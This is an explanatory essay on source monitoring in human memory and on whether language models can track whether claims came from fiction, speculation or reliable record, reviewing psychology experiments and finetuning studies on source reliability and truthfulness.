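# Can language models track whether a claim came from fiction, speculation or reliable record?

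## Source monitoring and what it would mean for a language model

Source monitoring is the psychologists' term for working out where a remembered claim or event came from. Suppose the sentence "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" comes to someone's mind. A sailor in a novel may have said it, or a friend may have guessed it in a quiz, or the person may seem to remember it from an atlas. How much trust the sentence deserves depends a good deal on which of these it was, and people often keep the sentence and lose the rest. (The atlas is the least likely. The US ocean agency NOAA gives the Pacific about 63 million square miles, by far the largest of the ocean basins, and ranks the Atlantic second.)

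Language models learn from novels, guesses and atlases, usually without labels to distinguish them. Experiments can test whether a model can later tell which claims came from which kind of text, but the answer also depends on what counts as telling. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than four decades. Their main claim is that people mostly work out the source of a memory when they need it, rather than storing it with the memory.

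### How people work out where a memory came from

Research on source monitoring began with a narrower problem, which Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called reality monitoring. In 1981 they asked how people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined, such as a memory of locking the front door from a memory of picturing it. *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* (Johnson, Foley and Leach, 1988) summarises their account, in which memories of perceived events have more sensory detail, on average, than memories of self-generated ones. Since this is only an average difference, people will mistake some imagined events for real ones, and this should happen more often the more alike the two kinds of memory are.

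Johnson and colleagues tested that prediction by having 24 students hear an assistant say some words and imagine hearing others. Some students imagined the words in their own voice, some in a third person's voice, and some in the assistant's. A few minutes later, they took a surprise memory test. All the groups recognised about 80% of the old words. Students who had used their own voice correctly identified whether they had heard or imagined 89% of the words they recognised, compared with 78% for the third person's voice and 62% for the assistant's. Guessing would give about half. Students who had used the assistant's voice classed more of their imagined words as heard (44%) than as imagined (34%). Each group had only seven to nine people, but a second experiment, with 15 women and a tape-recorded voice, found a difference in the same direction, with 75% correct for the subject's own voice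 and 64% for the speaker's.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, extended the account to sources of every kind, making reality monitoring one part of a larger theory. They also discussed the "incorporation of fiction into fact". The theory's central claim is that memories carry no tag identifying their source. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that a person recalls some features of an event and compares them with what memories from various sources are usually like. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, sort these features into context (place and time), sensory detail, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own thinking. For instance, a news story remembered with sound but no pictures probably came from the radio.

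Someone who read the ocean claim in a novel might also remember imagining a ship's deck and an opinionated character. Someone who heard it as a friend's quiz guess might remember the friend shrugging, and someone who saw it in an atlas might remember a blue double page. People infer the source from such details, usually quickly and without noticing. They check more slowly when a mistake would have serious consequences. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but stops trusting the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week.

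On this theory, the same process produces right and wrong attributions, so mistakes need no special explanation. They should become more common when sources resemble each other, when the person was distracted at the time, or when the person has to answer quickly. People also tend to mistake imagined things for perceived ones more often than the reverse. Garrison and colleagues found this in 45 adults, using word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy" in which participants either received the second word or had to supply it. One explanation they discuss is that people expect to remember having thought of something, so when they don't, they conclude that it came from outside.

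People sometimes infer a source without drawing on any memory of the original occasion. *Source memory for advertisements*, a study of how people remember where advertising messages came from, gives the example of a person who decides that a statement came from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such guesses are reliable only as long as sources behave as expected. People can also identify a source correctly without remembering much detail. In *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel asked people whether they actually remembered an item or just knew it, and many correct source judgments went with "just know". Both findings matter for language models, which may have to rely mostly on inference from content.

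### Why knowing the source is not enough

Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) argue in *Memory of Fictional Information* that remembering a claim's source does not settle, or at least does not always settle, whether the claim was fiction.

Reality monitoring can't separate a novel from an atlas, because both are external sources and the reader perceives printed words in either case. Source monitoring does better, but it settles whether a claim is fictional only if everything in the source has the same status. Many sources are mixed, such as children's books that teach real facts through talking animals. If an invented sailor in a novel remarks on the size of the Atlantic, remembering that the remark came from the novel doesn't tell the reader whether it is invented too or a fact about the real ocean. People can also know that something is fictional without remembering the source. Nearly everyone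 knows that unicorns are fictional, but hardly anyone could name the book or conversation that taught them so. Gander and colleagues add that naming a source doesn't explain why people go on to treat fictional information differently, for example by never trying to book a trip to see unicorns.

Gander and colleagues define information as fictional, for the person remembering it, when it came from an act of imagining and the person takes it to be "decoupled" from the real world, meaning that nobody intends it to be checked against reality. This excludes lies, fake news and honest mistakes, all of which purport to describe the real world. "Fictional" and "false" are therefore different properties, though the ocean claim shows how easily they are confused. The claim is an error in the quiz, but in the novel it may be a deliberate piece of characterisation that the author does not assert. Even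 then, it concerns a real ocean, and a reader can come to believe it as a fact of geography. Gander and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers who knew a story was fiction later came to believe this claim about the Atlantic.

They propose that three mechanisms separate memories of fact from memories of fiction. One is reasoning from content. Broomsticks don't fly, so a memory of flying broomsticks isn't a memory of fact. This reasoning is slow and conscious, happens only when the memory is recalled, and is useless against realistic fiction. A reader who doesn't know how big the oceans are will find nothing odd in the sailor's remark.

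Using source monitoring to tell whether a claim came from fiction takes an extra step, because the person must identify the source and then judge whether that source is fictional. This fails if the person picks the wrong source, or if the right one mixes fact with invention. It also fails when a person has encountered a piece of information so many times that they forget the particular occasions and keep only general knowledge with no source attached.

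The new proposal is an associative link, a stored connection between an item and the concept of fiction. Gander and colleagues use Santa Claus to motivate it. A man who looks like him could exist, so reasoning from content won't show that he is fictional, and few adults remember who told them the truth. Instead, they have "Santa Claus" connected to "fiction" in memory. Such a link forms when the information is first stored and works quickly afterwards. It can attach to only part of a story, so it can handle a book that mixes fact and fiction. Gander and colleagues hold that people take information as factual by default, so people will treat an item as fact if its link is weak or never formed.

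The researchers offer the characteristics of each mechanism as untested hypotheses, and say that earlier research had suggested only source monitoring. They propose teaching people new facts and fictions from several sources, then measuring separately how well they remember the source and the fictional status. They predict that the two scores will be unrelated. That seems too strong even on their own account, since anyone who decides that Hogwarts is invented by recalling the Harry Potter books is using the source to work out the status. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that people can often remember the status after forgetting the source. Unicorns are decent evidence for this, since people can know that unicorns are fictional without remembering where they learned it.

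### How a language model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate, for a given text, the probability of each word or part of a word that could come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text and computes what the model predicts at each point. Suppose the passage runs "the largest ocean on Earth is the" and the atlas it came from continues with "Pacific". The program adjusts the weights slightly to make "Pacific" more probable there, and it repeats this process over trillions of words. Pretraining thus lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the piece of text at position t and p is the probability the model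 gave it based on everything before it in the passage. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true or where it came from.

So when the passage comes from the novel and the sailor's next word is "Atlantic", the program adjusts the weights towards "Atlantic" just as it would for any other text. It doesn't record which book the sentence came from. But the model uses the surrounding words to make its prediction, so it will predict better if it gives "Atlantic" a higher probability in a boastful sailor's speech than in a table of ocean areas. Any sensitivity to source that a model gets from ordinary pretraining has to arise in this way, as a by-product of learning to predict the next word.

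Finetuning is further training of the same weights on a smaller set of text, typically to turn a general text predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers may train the model on sample conversations written for the purpose, or have it produce answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, which may include whole documents, and the model continues from it.

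A claim in a model's answer can therefore come from the prompt, as information in context, or from the weights, as what researchers call parametric knowledge. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, an early study that the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as representative, tested the weights alone by asking models for facts without giving them any documents. When a model can draw on both sources, it can be hard to tell which one it used. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024), models that had only been pretrained often answered a question correctly when none of the documents in the prompt contained the answer, although the instructions were to decline in that case.

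*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) represents a piece of knowledge as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Earth, largest ocean, Pacific). If a model answers a question about s and r with o, the triple counts as parametric knowledge, even if it is false. By this definition, a model that answered "Atlantic" would have parametric knowledge that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The triple doesn't include a source, so a test built on such triples can establish what a model answers, but not whether the model retains any information about where the claim came from, such as a novel, a quiz or an atlas.

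### Four questions that are easy to run together

Whether a model "knows where a claim came from" can mean several things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

Provenance is the particular source of a claim, such as a novel or a friend. Epistemic status is whether the claim was offered as fiction, speculation or record. Someone can know that unicorns are fictional without remembering where they learned about them. A reader can also know that a sailor's remark came from a novel but, because the novel contains real geography, be unsure whether the remark was offered as fiction or fact.

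Truth is separate from both. The novelist could have given the sailor the right answer, and "the Pacific is the largest ocean" would then be a true sentence in a work of fiction. The friend's guess might have been correct. An atlas with a misprint would be a record that contains a false claim. Epistemic status is evidence about truth, and often good evidence, but a model that treated everything in novels as false would get a great deal of history and geography wrong.

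A model's confidence in a claim can fail to reflect whether the claim is true or where it came from. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are correct, so that about 70% of the claims it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) uses the Atlantic sentence to discuss how people rate statements they have met before as more truthful than new ones. *More than true or false*, a study of how readers handle scientific claims, reports a suggestion by Brashier and Marsh that people make quick judgments of truth from how often claims are true in general, how easy the statement is to process, and whether it fits what they remember. These cues don't include the reliability of the source. A model whose confidence rose with the number of times a sentence appeared in its training text would have a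 similar weakness.

In an experiment, a model that answers "Pacific" has got the truth question right. It could give that answer whether it has no trace of the novel or has a clear one and discounts it. Correctly calling Sherlock Holmes fictional gives some evidence about a model's grasp of epistemic status, but doesn't show which of the many texts mentioning Holmes taught it that he is fictional.

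### What the three mechanisms would look like in a model

Reasoning from content carries over most directly to a language model. A model can compare a claim with the other things its weights make probable, and can do so at length if it writes out its reasoning before answering. This should work well for the sailor's remark, since correct statements about the Pacific are presumably far more common in the training text than the error. But judging the remark false doesn't establish that it came from fiction. That takes a further step, because the reasoning alone can't distinguish a novelist's invention from a friend's bad guess. If a claim is realistic and the model has no other information about it, as with the name of a minor harbour official in 1840, the model has nothing to compare it with.

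For a language model, source monitoring would mean recovering information about a claim's source document from the model's weights, then judging what sort of document it was. A model might reproduce the sentence along with its neighbours and so place it in a sea story. It might also guess a source that fits the content, as people do when they attribute a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it sounds left-wing. Such a guess looks like memory but may involve none. Psychologists' formal models separate true memory for a source from guessing, and tests of language models have to do something equivalent. They should probably use claims whose wording and subject give no hint of their source, because a model could attribute a claim about a dragon to a fantasy novel without remembering where it came from.

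A link to the concept of fiction would be some property of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that is present for unicorns and Santa Claus but not for horses. Pretraining could plausibly produce such a link, since "unicorn" must often appear near "mythical" or "legend". Researchers can look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. The link is probably strongest for famous inventions, which other writers discuss as inventions. Few people have written that a particular fictional sailor's remark about the Atlantic is invented, so a model may well learn a claim like that without any link to fiction. It would then treat the claim as fact if models share the human default of believing unmarked information, but the training formula alone doesn't establish whether they share that default.

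The comparison with people is weakest where the 1993 framework offers most. Human source monitoring relies on sensory detail and memory of the occasion, such as the voice, the armchair or the friend's shrug, and a model has neither. Many current models also train on images and sound, but these give the model more material to learn from without any episode of looking or listening. Nor did the model ponder the novel during pretraining in a way it could later recall, so it also lacks the traces of thinking that help people recognize their own inventions. Of the cues that Garrison and colleagues list, only meaning is clearly still available, along with any place or date the text stated. The weights may keep some statistical trace of when in training a sentence appeared, or of which sentences appeared with it, but nothing in the training procedure puts a trace there for later use, and one would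 have to show that the model can draw on it.

Gander and colleagues suggest that people lose the source of a fact after meeting it many times. A model's training text may state that the Pacific is the largest ocean many thousands of times. The question of which document the model learned this fact from probably has no good answer, because it did not learn it from any single one. Tracing a claim to its source makes most sense for rare claims, but these are also the claims a model is least likely to have retained.

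The situation is nearly reversed for text in the prompt, because the model has the exact words available, which people rarely do. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) notes that, in a word-pair test of whether models can pick out their own words, a model can retrieve a word that is still in the prompt without inferring where it came from. If a user pastes in the page of the novel, the model can consult the passage about the sailor and his ship, and perhaps the book's title, but it has no page to consult for a sentence it learned in pretraining.

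## How people come to believe what they read in fiction

People often learn real facts from novels and films. This is mostly harmless, since novelists tend to get background geography and history right. Psychologists study what happens when a story is wrong by planting errors in short stories and later testing readers on facts about the real world. The readers know they read a story, and the experimenters know which claims it contained, so the experimenters can measure how often readers repeat those claims as facts.

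### What readers take from a story

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read a series of short stories and, after a short delay, take a general-knowledge test. In one version of such a story, a character might mention in passing that Roger Bannister was the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. In another, the character names Jesse Owens instead. A third version leaves the runner out, giving a baseline for how often people answer "Bannister" or "Owens" when the story hasn't named either.

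Across three experiments, reading an answer in a story made people more likely to give it on a later test, whether it was right or wrong. The readers were aware of using the stories, but reading an answer there also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was an error that people rarely made without the story. This differs slightly from source amnesia, in which people remember a fact but forget where it came from. These readers could recognise the story as a source and still believe they had already known the answer.

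People taking a general-knowledge test may write down whatever comes to mind first, so their answers don't quite establish what they believe. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, therefore asked for judgments of truth. In their first experiment, 28 undergraduates read a 19-page story whose characters discuss 16 everyday topics. The characters make a true claim about half of the topics, such as that seat belts save lives, and a false claim about the other half, such as that mental illness is contagious. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the students judged statements about these topics and were told to answer by what is true in everyday life. They made twice as many mistakes on the topics with false claims as on those with true ones. The topics weren't obscure, since 30 other students choosing between the true and false versions were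 correct about 92% of the time.

### Knowing the right answer beforehand

Fazio, Barber and colleagues, in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people questions such as which ocean is the largest, and two weeks later gave them stories containing errors. On the final test, people gave the stories' wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly at the start. The stories affected people's answers about as much when they had known the fact as when they hadn't.

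One explanation is that memories compete. In an example from Rapp and colleagues, a person who reads that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky stores that association alongside the older, correct one with Frankfort. When tested, the person recalls whichever is more available. If this is right, people may still know that Frankfort is the capital when they answer "Louisville".

If the competition account is right, making the correct answer more available should help people resist errors. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* reports that people resisted the errors better if they had studied the correct answers a few minutes before reading, but not if they had recalled the answers themselves. This difference is hard to explain on the competition account, because an answer someone has just recalled should be about as available as one they have just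 read.

Readers can also pick up errors that a story never states. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, used stories with correct, neutral or misleading references from which readers could deduce something further. Suppose one character says that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and another says that the deepest trench in the world is in the largest ocean. A reader who combines the two remarks will conclude that the trench is in the Atlantic, when it is in the Pacific. Butler and colleagues found that readers drew both correct and incorrect conclusions in this way and later used them to answer general-knowledge questions.

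Drawing a conclusion that never appeared in print is better evidence of belief than repeating an answer that did. *Illusory implications*, a study of whether merely reading a statement changes belief in what it implies, proposes the stricter test of whether reading a statement makes people rate a conflicting one as less true. A repeated sentence can seem truer just because it is easier to process, even if nothing else the person believes has changed, but it is much harder to see how that ease could lower their rating of a conflicting statement. So if reading that the Atlantic is the largest ocean lowered people's ratings of "the Pacific is the largest ocean", that would suggest a real change in belief.

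### Warnings and closer reading

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories they would read contained mistakes, but this didn't reduce their reliance on the stories. In a second experiment, every student received the warning, and some read stories written at a 6th-grade level while others read them at a 12th-grade level. The easier text should have left more attention free for catching errors, but it made no difference. Only the third experiment had some success, with readers absorbing fewer errors, though still some, when they pressed a key each time they noticed one.

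Dreyer (2013), summarising these experiments on a blog about the psychology of fiction, reports that people repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading. Most of the errors people repeat therefore seem to be ones they didn't notice. The figure may exaggerate the benefit of noticing, since people presumably catch errors on the subjects they know best.

Paying more attention isn't enough to keep readers from relying on false information in a story. Rapp and colleagues report that rereading, slower presentation and pointing out possible errors had all failed in earlier work, and that some of these measures increased reliance on the false information. In their own experiments, asking readers to correct each inaccuracy as they went substantially reduced later mistakes. Correcting an error requires readers to recall the right answer and compare it with the text, which people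 seem able to do but don't usually do while reading a story.

Calling a story fiction does not necessarily change how people read it. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave 1,742 people online a short story introduced as based on either true or fictional events. The label made no difference to reading behaviour. Earlier studies had found that people read "newspaper" texts faster than "literature", so the size of the contrast between labels may matter.

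### Whether people accept a claim before they judge it

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone offered a more general explanation in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993). On the ordinary view, which they trace to Descartes, a person first understands a claim and then decides whether to accept it. They defend Spinoza's view that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. An interruption should disturb acceptance and rejection equally if Descartes is right, but if Spinoza is right, people who are interrupted should mistake false claims for true ones more often than true ones for false.

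In one set of experiments, people read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false. Some participants had to search for digits at the same time. These distracted readers recommended longer prison terms when the false statements made the crime look worse, although they knew what the colours meant. Readers without the second task were much better at setting the false statements aside.

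Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, describe a view of persuasion by fiction in which readers automatically believe every assertion, even one labeled false, and must then make an effort to correct the belief. Readers absorbed in a plot have little reason to make that effort.

Critics have replied that checking can be automatic too. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) had people read simple statements one word at a time and say whether the last word was spelled correctly. *More than true or false* explains that people took longer to say "yes" to a correctly spelled word when it completed a false statement. The task had nothing to do with truth, so the delay suggests that they had registered the falsehood without trying to. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) objected that in some of Gilbert's materials, learning that a statement is false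 tells the reader almost nothing, so there is little to remember in its place. They found that when knowing a statement was false was informative, people could withhold belief even if interrupted.

The automatic check also has limits, because it compares a claim with what the reader already believes and happens to have in mind. *More than true or false* used a similar task with claims about public scientific controversies, in experiments with 84 and 226 participants. False claims that conflicted with a person's beliefs slowed their responses, but false claims that fitted those beliefs caused no significant delay. In one model the study describes, a text brings a reader's knowledge to mind only when it overlaps strongly enough with that knowledge.

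This makes it hard to defend the strong version of accept-first, in which understanding always brings belief. A weaker version seems right for stories: readers often don't check incidental claims, and they use unchecked claims as if they were true. That would explain why Fazio's readers, who knew about the Pacific, still learned errors, and why pressing a key helped when a general warning didn't.

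### How a story's influence can grow

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) reported that a fictional story containing false assertions about the world affected readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading, even though memories usually fade. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty had recovered two weeks later.

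Forgetting the source could produce this pattern, which researchers on persuasion call a sleeper effect. Write the influence of a claim as m(1 − ds), where m is how well the reader remembers the claim, s is how well they remember that it came from fiction, and d is how heavily they discount fiction. Suppose a reader who discounts fiction by 0.6 starts with m = 1 and s = 0.9. The influence is 0.46. If two weeks later m has fallen to 0.8 but s has fallen to 0.2, the influence is about 0.70. The reader remembers the claim less well and is more persuaded by it. (These numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

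The calculation also shows that the explanation fails if d is zero, because forgetting the source then adds no influence, and influence just falls as readers forget the claim. The experiments on warnings suggest that readers discount passing facts in stories very little. Influence is therefore more likely to grow over time for claims that readers resist at first, perhaps because characters argue for them openly, than for a passing remark about the size of an ocean. Marsh and colleagues tested people again after a week and found that the stories' effects were strongest for items that had also been on the first test. Giving an answer once probably helped people remember it, which would make errors last for a reason other than forgetting the source.

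### A lost source or a missing link

Most researchers have explained learning from fiction as source misattribution, in which a person remembers a claim but wrongly traces it to a factual source. Gander and colleagues instead propose that the person links the claim only weakly, or not at all, to the concept of fiction, and so can be misled even when they remember the book.

Some results fit the rival account better. In the conference poster *Four reasons why source monitoring cannot explain how people handle fictional information*, Gander points out that people apply information from stories to the real world even when they realise the information is fictional, whereas learning that a source is unreliable normally makes people adjust their beliefs. Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that older children remembered sources better than younger children but learned more errors from stories. They attribute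 the extra errors to the older children's better memory for the misinformation itself. Forgetting the source could still matter among children of the same age, but it can't explain why the older children learned more errors.

The link account also has a problem if people who realised that information was fictional had linked it to fiction and still used it. A defender can answer that readers knew the story was fiction without linking each remark in it to fiction. That is plausible for a remark about oceans, since many such remarks in novels are true. But this answer makes the account hard to refute unless researchers measure the link separately from the error it is supposed to explain.

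Gander and colleagues suggest distracting people. A second task during recall should interfere with slow, deliberate reasoning about the source but not with the link. But they also describe a fast, unconscious kind of source monitoring. Like the link, it should be impaired by distraction during reading and not during recall, so this test can't distinguish it from the link.

The other test that Gander and colleagues propose measures memory for source and for fictional status separately. It would be more decisive if it used a book that mixes fact and invention. If misattribution causes the errors, they should be concentrated in items that people no longer trace to the book. The link account predicts many errors even on items that people trace to it correctly. If the link account is right, reminding people which book an item came from would help little.

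### What to test in any learner

These experiments suggest several tests for any learner, human or machine, that encounters fiction and fact together, including one that concerns plausibility. *More than true or false* cites evidence that readers rely on false information much more when they find it plausible, so a test is more informative if it uses realistic false claims, each ideally paired with a true version that looks equally likely.

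Marsh and colleagues found that reading the stories again increased their effect, although a second reading adds no evidence. Repetition therefore needs a separate test, in which an experimenter repeats a claim within one source for some learners and spreads it across several independent sources for others. A learner that keeps track of sources should gain more confidence from the independent sources.

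To test whether learners believe a claim because they have forgotten its source, an experimenter has to ask about both the claim and the source, soon after learning and again later. If the claim gains influence as memory of the source fades, the result would match the pattern Appel and Richter reported. If the claim's influence is already high while the learner can still name the source, forgetting is not the main cause.

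Testing a warning also takes two measurements, since a learner may understand the warning when it appears and ignore it later. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) studied claims that people first took to be correct and that the experimenters then retracted. Such claims can keep affecting people's reasoning even when they remember the retraction well, and a detailed warning about this effect reduced it but did not eliminate it. The experimenter therefore has to ask the learner whether a text was fiction, and later ask a question that depends on the claim without mentioning the text.

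## How training on mixed text teaches a model about its sources

Novels and encyclopedias are written so differently that a model would predict the words of both badly if it treated them alike. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, measured the difference with BERT, an early Google model that fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. They trained one copy on two billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus half a billion words of novels.

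On novels that neither model was trained on, the Wikipedia model correctly guessed 54% of the hidden words and the mixed model 66%. On new Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia model was ahead by 65% to 63%. So training on novels helped a lot with fiction and did little harm on Wikipedia. The mixed model may have done slightly worse there only because it was trained on less Wikipedia text. It seems that one set of weights can hold both kinds of text without much interference, provided the model can tell them apart from the surrounding words.

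Roland and So also had the models generate sentences without a prompt. The Wikipedia model wrote about elections, nesting birds and hit singles. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue and another quarter narrated characters' thoughts or actions, although novels had supplied only a quarter of its training words. The sample was only fifty sentences, but it suggests that the mix of text a model produces by default needn't match the mix in its training data.

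### Guessing the kind of text

A good predictor of mixed text has to combine a guess about the source with what each kind of source tends to say:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(answer | s)

Here s stands for each type of source, such as stories or records. P(s | prompt) is the probability that the prompt comes from type s, and P(answer | s) is how often that type gives this answer to this question. Pretraining pushes the model's predictions towards those the formula would give, without anyone programming the formula in, because those predictions have the lowest average loss.

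Suppose the largest ocean is given as "Atlantic" with probability 0.9 in stories, far more often than in real ones, and with probability 0.02 in records. If the prompt has a 5% chance of being from a story, the probability of "Atlantic" is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064. If the chance is 50%, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46. The model's information about oceans is the same in both cases. A single phrase 19 times as common in stories as in records would be enough to raise the chance of a story from 5% to 50%.

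A model can therefore give a wrong answer because it has misidentified the kind of text it is continuing or because it is wrong about what records contain. An experimenter can separate these causes by asking the same question in prompts that look like a novel, an atlas and a quiz. Answering "Atlantic" only in the novel prompt would be good prediction, while giving that answer in the atlas prompt would be an error about oceans.

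The formula works for oceans because the training text contains both stories and records about them. It may not work for a claim that appears only in stories. For example, a novel might name an invented harbour official in 1840. One model might give that name a probability of 0.9 in a story and almost zero in a record, while another gives it 0.9 in both. Their training loss is identical because the training text contains no record of who held the post. The probability a model gives the name in a record therefore depends on how training on other claims generalises to this one.

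Ideally, a model would learn from thousands of other cases that people who appear only in novels don't appear in port registers. But records seldom include a note that someone never existed, so the model gets few direct corrections. It would have to learn something general about which sources to trust and apply it to claims that nothing else in its training confirms or denies.

### Learning which sources to trust

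Two early experiments tested whether finetuning can teach a model about its sources. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, on descriptions of 60 made-up chatbots. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the finetuning text also included descriptions with no outlet attached that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

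The model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the test chatbots when the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 100% when they agreed nine times in ten, and 92% when they agreed three times in four. When they agreed with each outlet half the time, so that neither was more reliable, the figure was 60%. In the three-in-four case, a model that reproduced the proportions in its training would have given TechNews's version only 75% of the time, but it would score higher if it usually gave the answer it calculated to be more likely.

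"Reliable" means little more here than agreeing with other text. The chatbots don't exist, so the model could succeed by learning that unattributed text tends to agree with TechNews. Much of pretraining may offer no better evidence of reliability, since a model that has only text can check a source only against other text. Sources that repeat a popular error would then look reliable. The test also measured only recall. When Berglund and colleagues tried having the model act as the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

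Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model later learns from it. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and gave famous people random strings of letters as aliases. In the first stage of finetuning, they trained the model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag standing for a source and "xyz" is the alias. They also trained it on separate questions and answers, such as one in which xyz was a queen. Definitions with one tag always matched these answers, and definitions with a second tag never did.

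In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, but no questions or answers. The researchers then asked it about the people behind those aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, and they describe the difference as small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and its training loss was essentially the same for both. It had apparently learned in the first stage to take more from text with the reliable tag.

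The gap grew as the tags better predicted which definitions fitted the answers, and disappeared when the tags had no predictive value. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on the evidence about individual aliases. It absorbed definitions more when they had the good tag but contradicted the answers than when they had the bad tag but fitted the answers.

The effect was stronger in larger models and became noticeable at one billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model has to know, for instance, that Socrates didn't live in Britain before it can notice that a definition is wrong. The effect generally vanished when the alias came after the person's name, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The effect also appeared in other language models and in an image classifier that used pictures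 of digits instead of words.

In the second stage, the researchers gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this. If the model had learned to give extra weight to definitions with the reliable tag, it should have done better on those, so on this test it may mostly have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag. But when the researchers ran the two stages as one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

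The experiment also bears on whether a model retains information about its sources. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations during questions about an alias to identify which tag had introduced it. The probes failed with the usual word order, even though the tag had affected how well the model learned the definition. They succeeded when the tag came after the alias, probably because next-word prediction trains a model to produce what follows, so it learns to go from alias to tag only if the tag comes second. The failure suggests that a model can learn less from a bad source without later being able to identify that source, though a failed probe is only weak evidence that information is missing. Johnson and her colleagues theorize that people, by contrast, mostly judge the source when they recall the claim.

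Later work has mostly reinterpreted these results or made them look more fragile. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats the results as inference to an explanation, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because this would explain why its statements agree with other training text. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models often don't see several documents together in training, let alone several on the same subject. Ordinary pretraining therefore gives them little direct practice at comparing sources. Developers can make the source explicit by putting a web address before each document, but the model still has to learn what the address implies.

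A follow-up paper, *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), found that finetuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes the models believe the claim. According to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents were presented as fictitious or as coming from an unreliable source.

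A difference in training can explain why this result seems to contradict the experiment with tags. In the first stage of that experiment, a model that treated bad definitions as true would have predicted the answers less accurately. But a model can predict documents that only carry a warning well whether or not it treats the claim as true elsewhere. Like the novel about the harbour official, these documents don't determine how the model will treat the claim elsewhere, and the models apparently came to treat it as true.

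### How a signal for truth could arise

Neither experiment explains how a model could tell reliable text from unreliable text in ordinary pretraining, where nobody supplies tags. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) suggests that truthful sources resemble each other. The BBC and the *New York Times* share a formal style and many beliefs, so a model can predict both better by treating them as members of a group, which the researchers call a persona. Once the model places a passage in that group, it can predict truthful statements even on topics that source has never covered.

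The main tests used Alpaca, a small early instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe could predict from the question alone, somewhat better than chance, whether the model would answer truthfully. Finetuning on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74% as scored by an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% as judged by the researchers. Finetuning on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness.

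It is unclear how much of that gain came from a general tendency to be truthful. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Finetuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, so there is better evidence that untruthfulness generalizes to new questions than that truthfulness does.

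In a more controlled experiment, researchers trained tiny models from scratch on arithmetic equations, each beginning with a symbol for its author. Every operation had a true meaning and a false one, and some authors mostly used the true meanings while others mostly used the false ones. For certain authors, the training data included only three of the four operations. When the data contained a group of consistently truthful authors, the models extended an author's truthfulness or untruthfulness to the fourth operation. When each author was right about a different pair of operations, there was no such group, and the models even tended to give false answers for the most truthful of the authors they were tested on.

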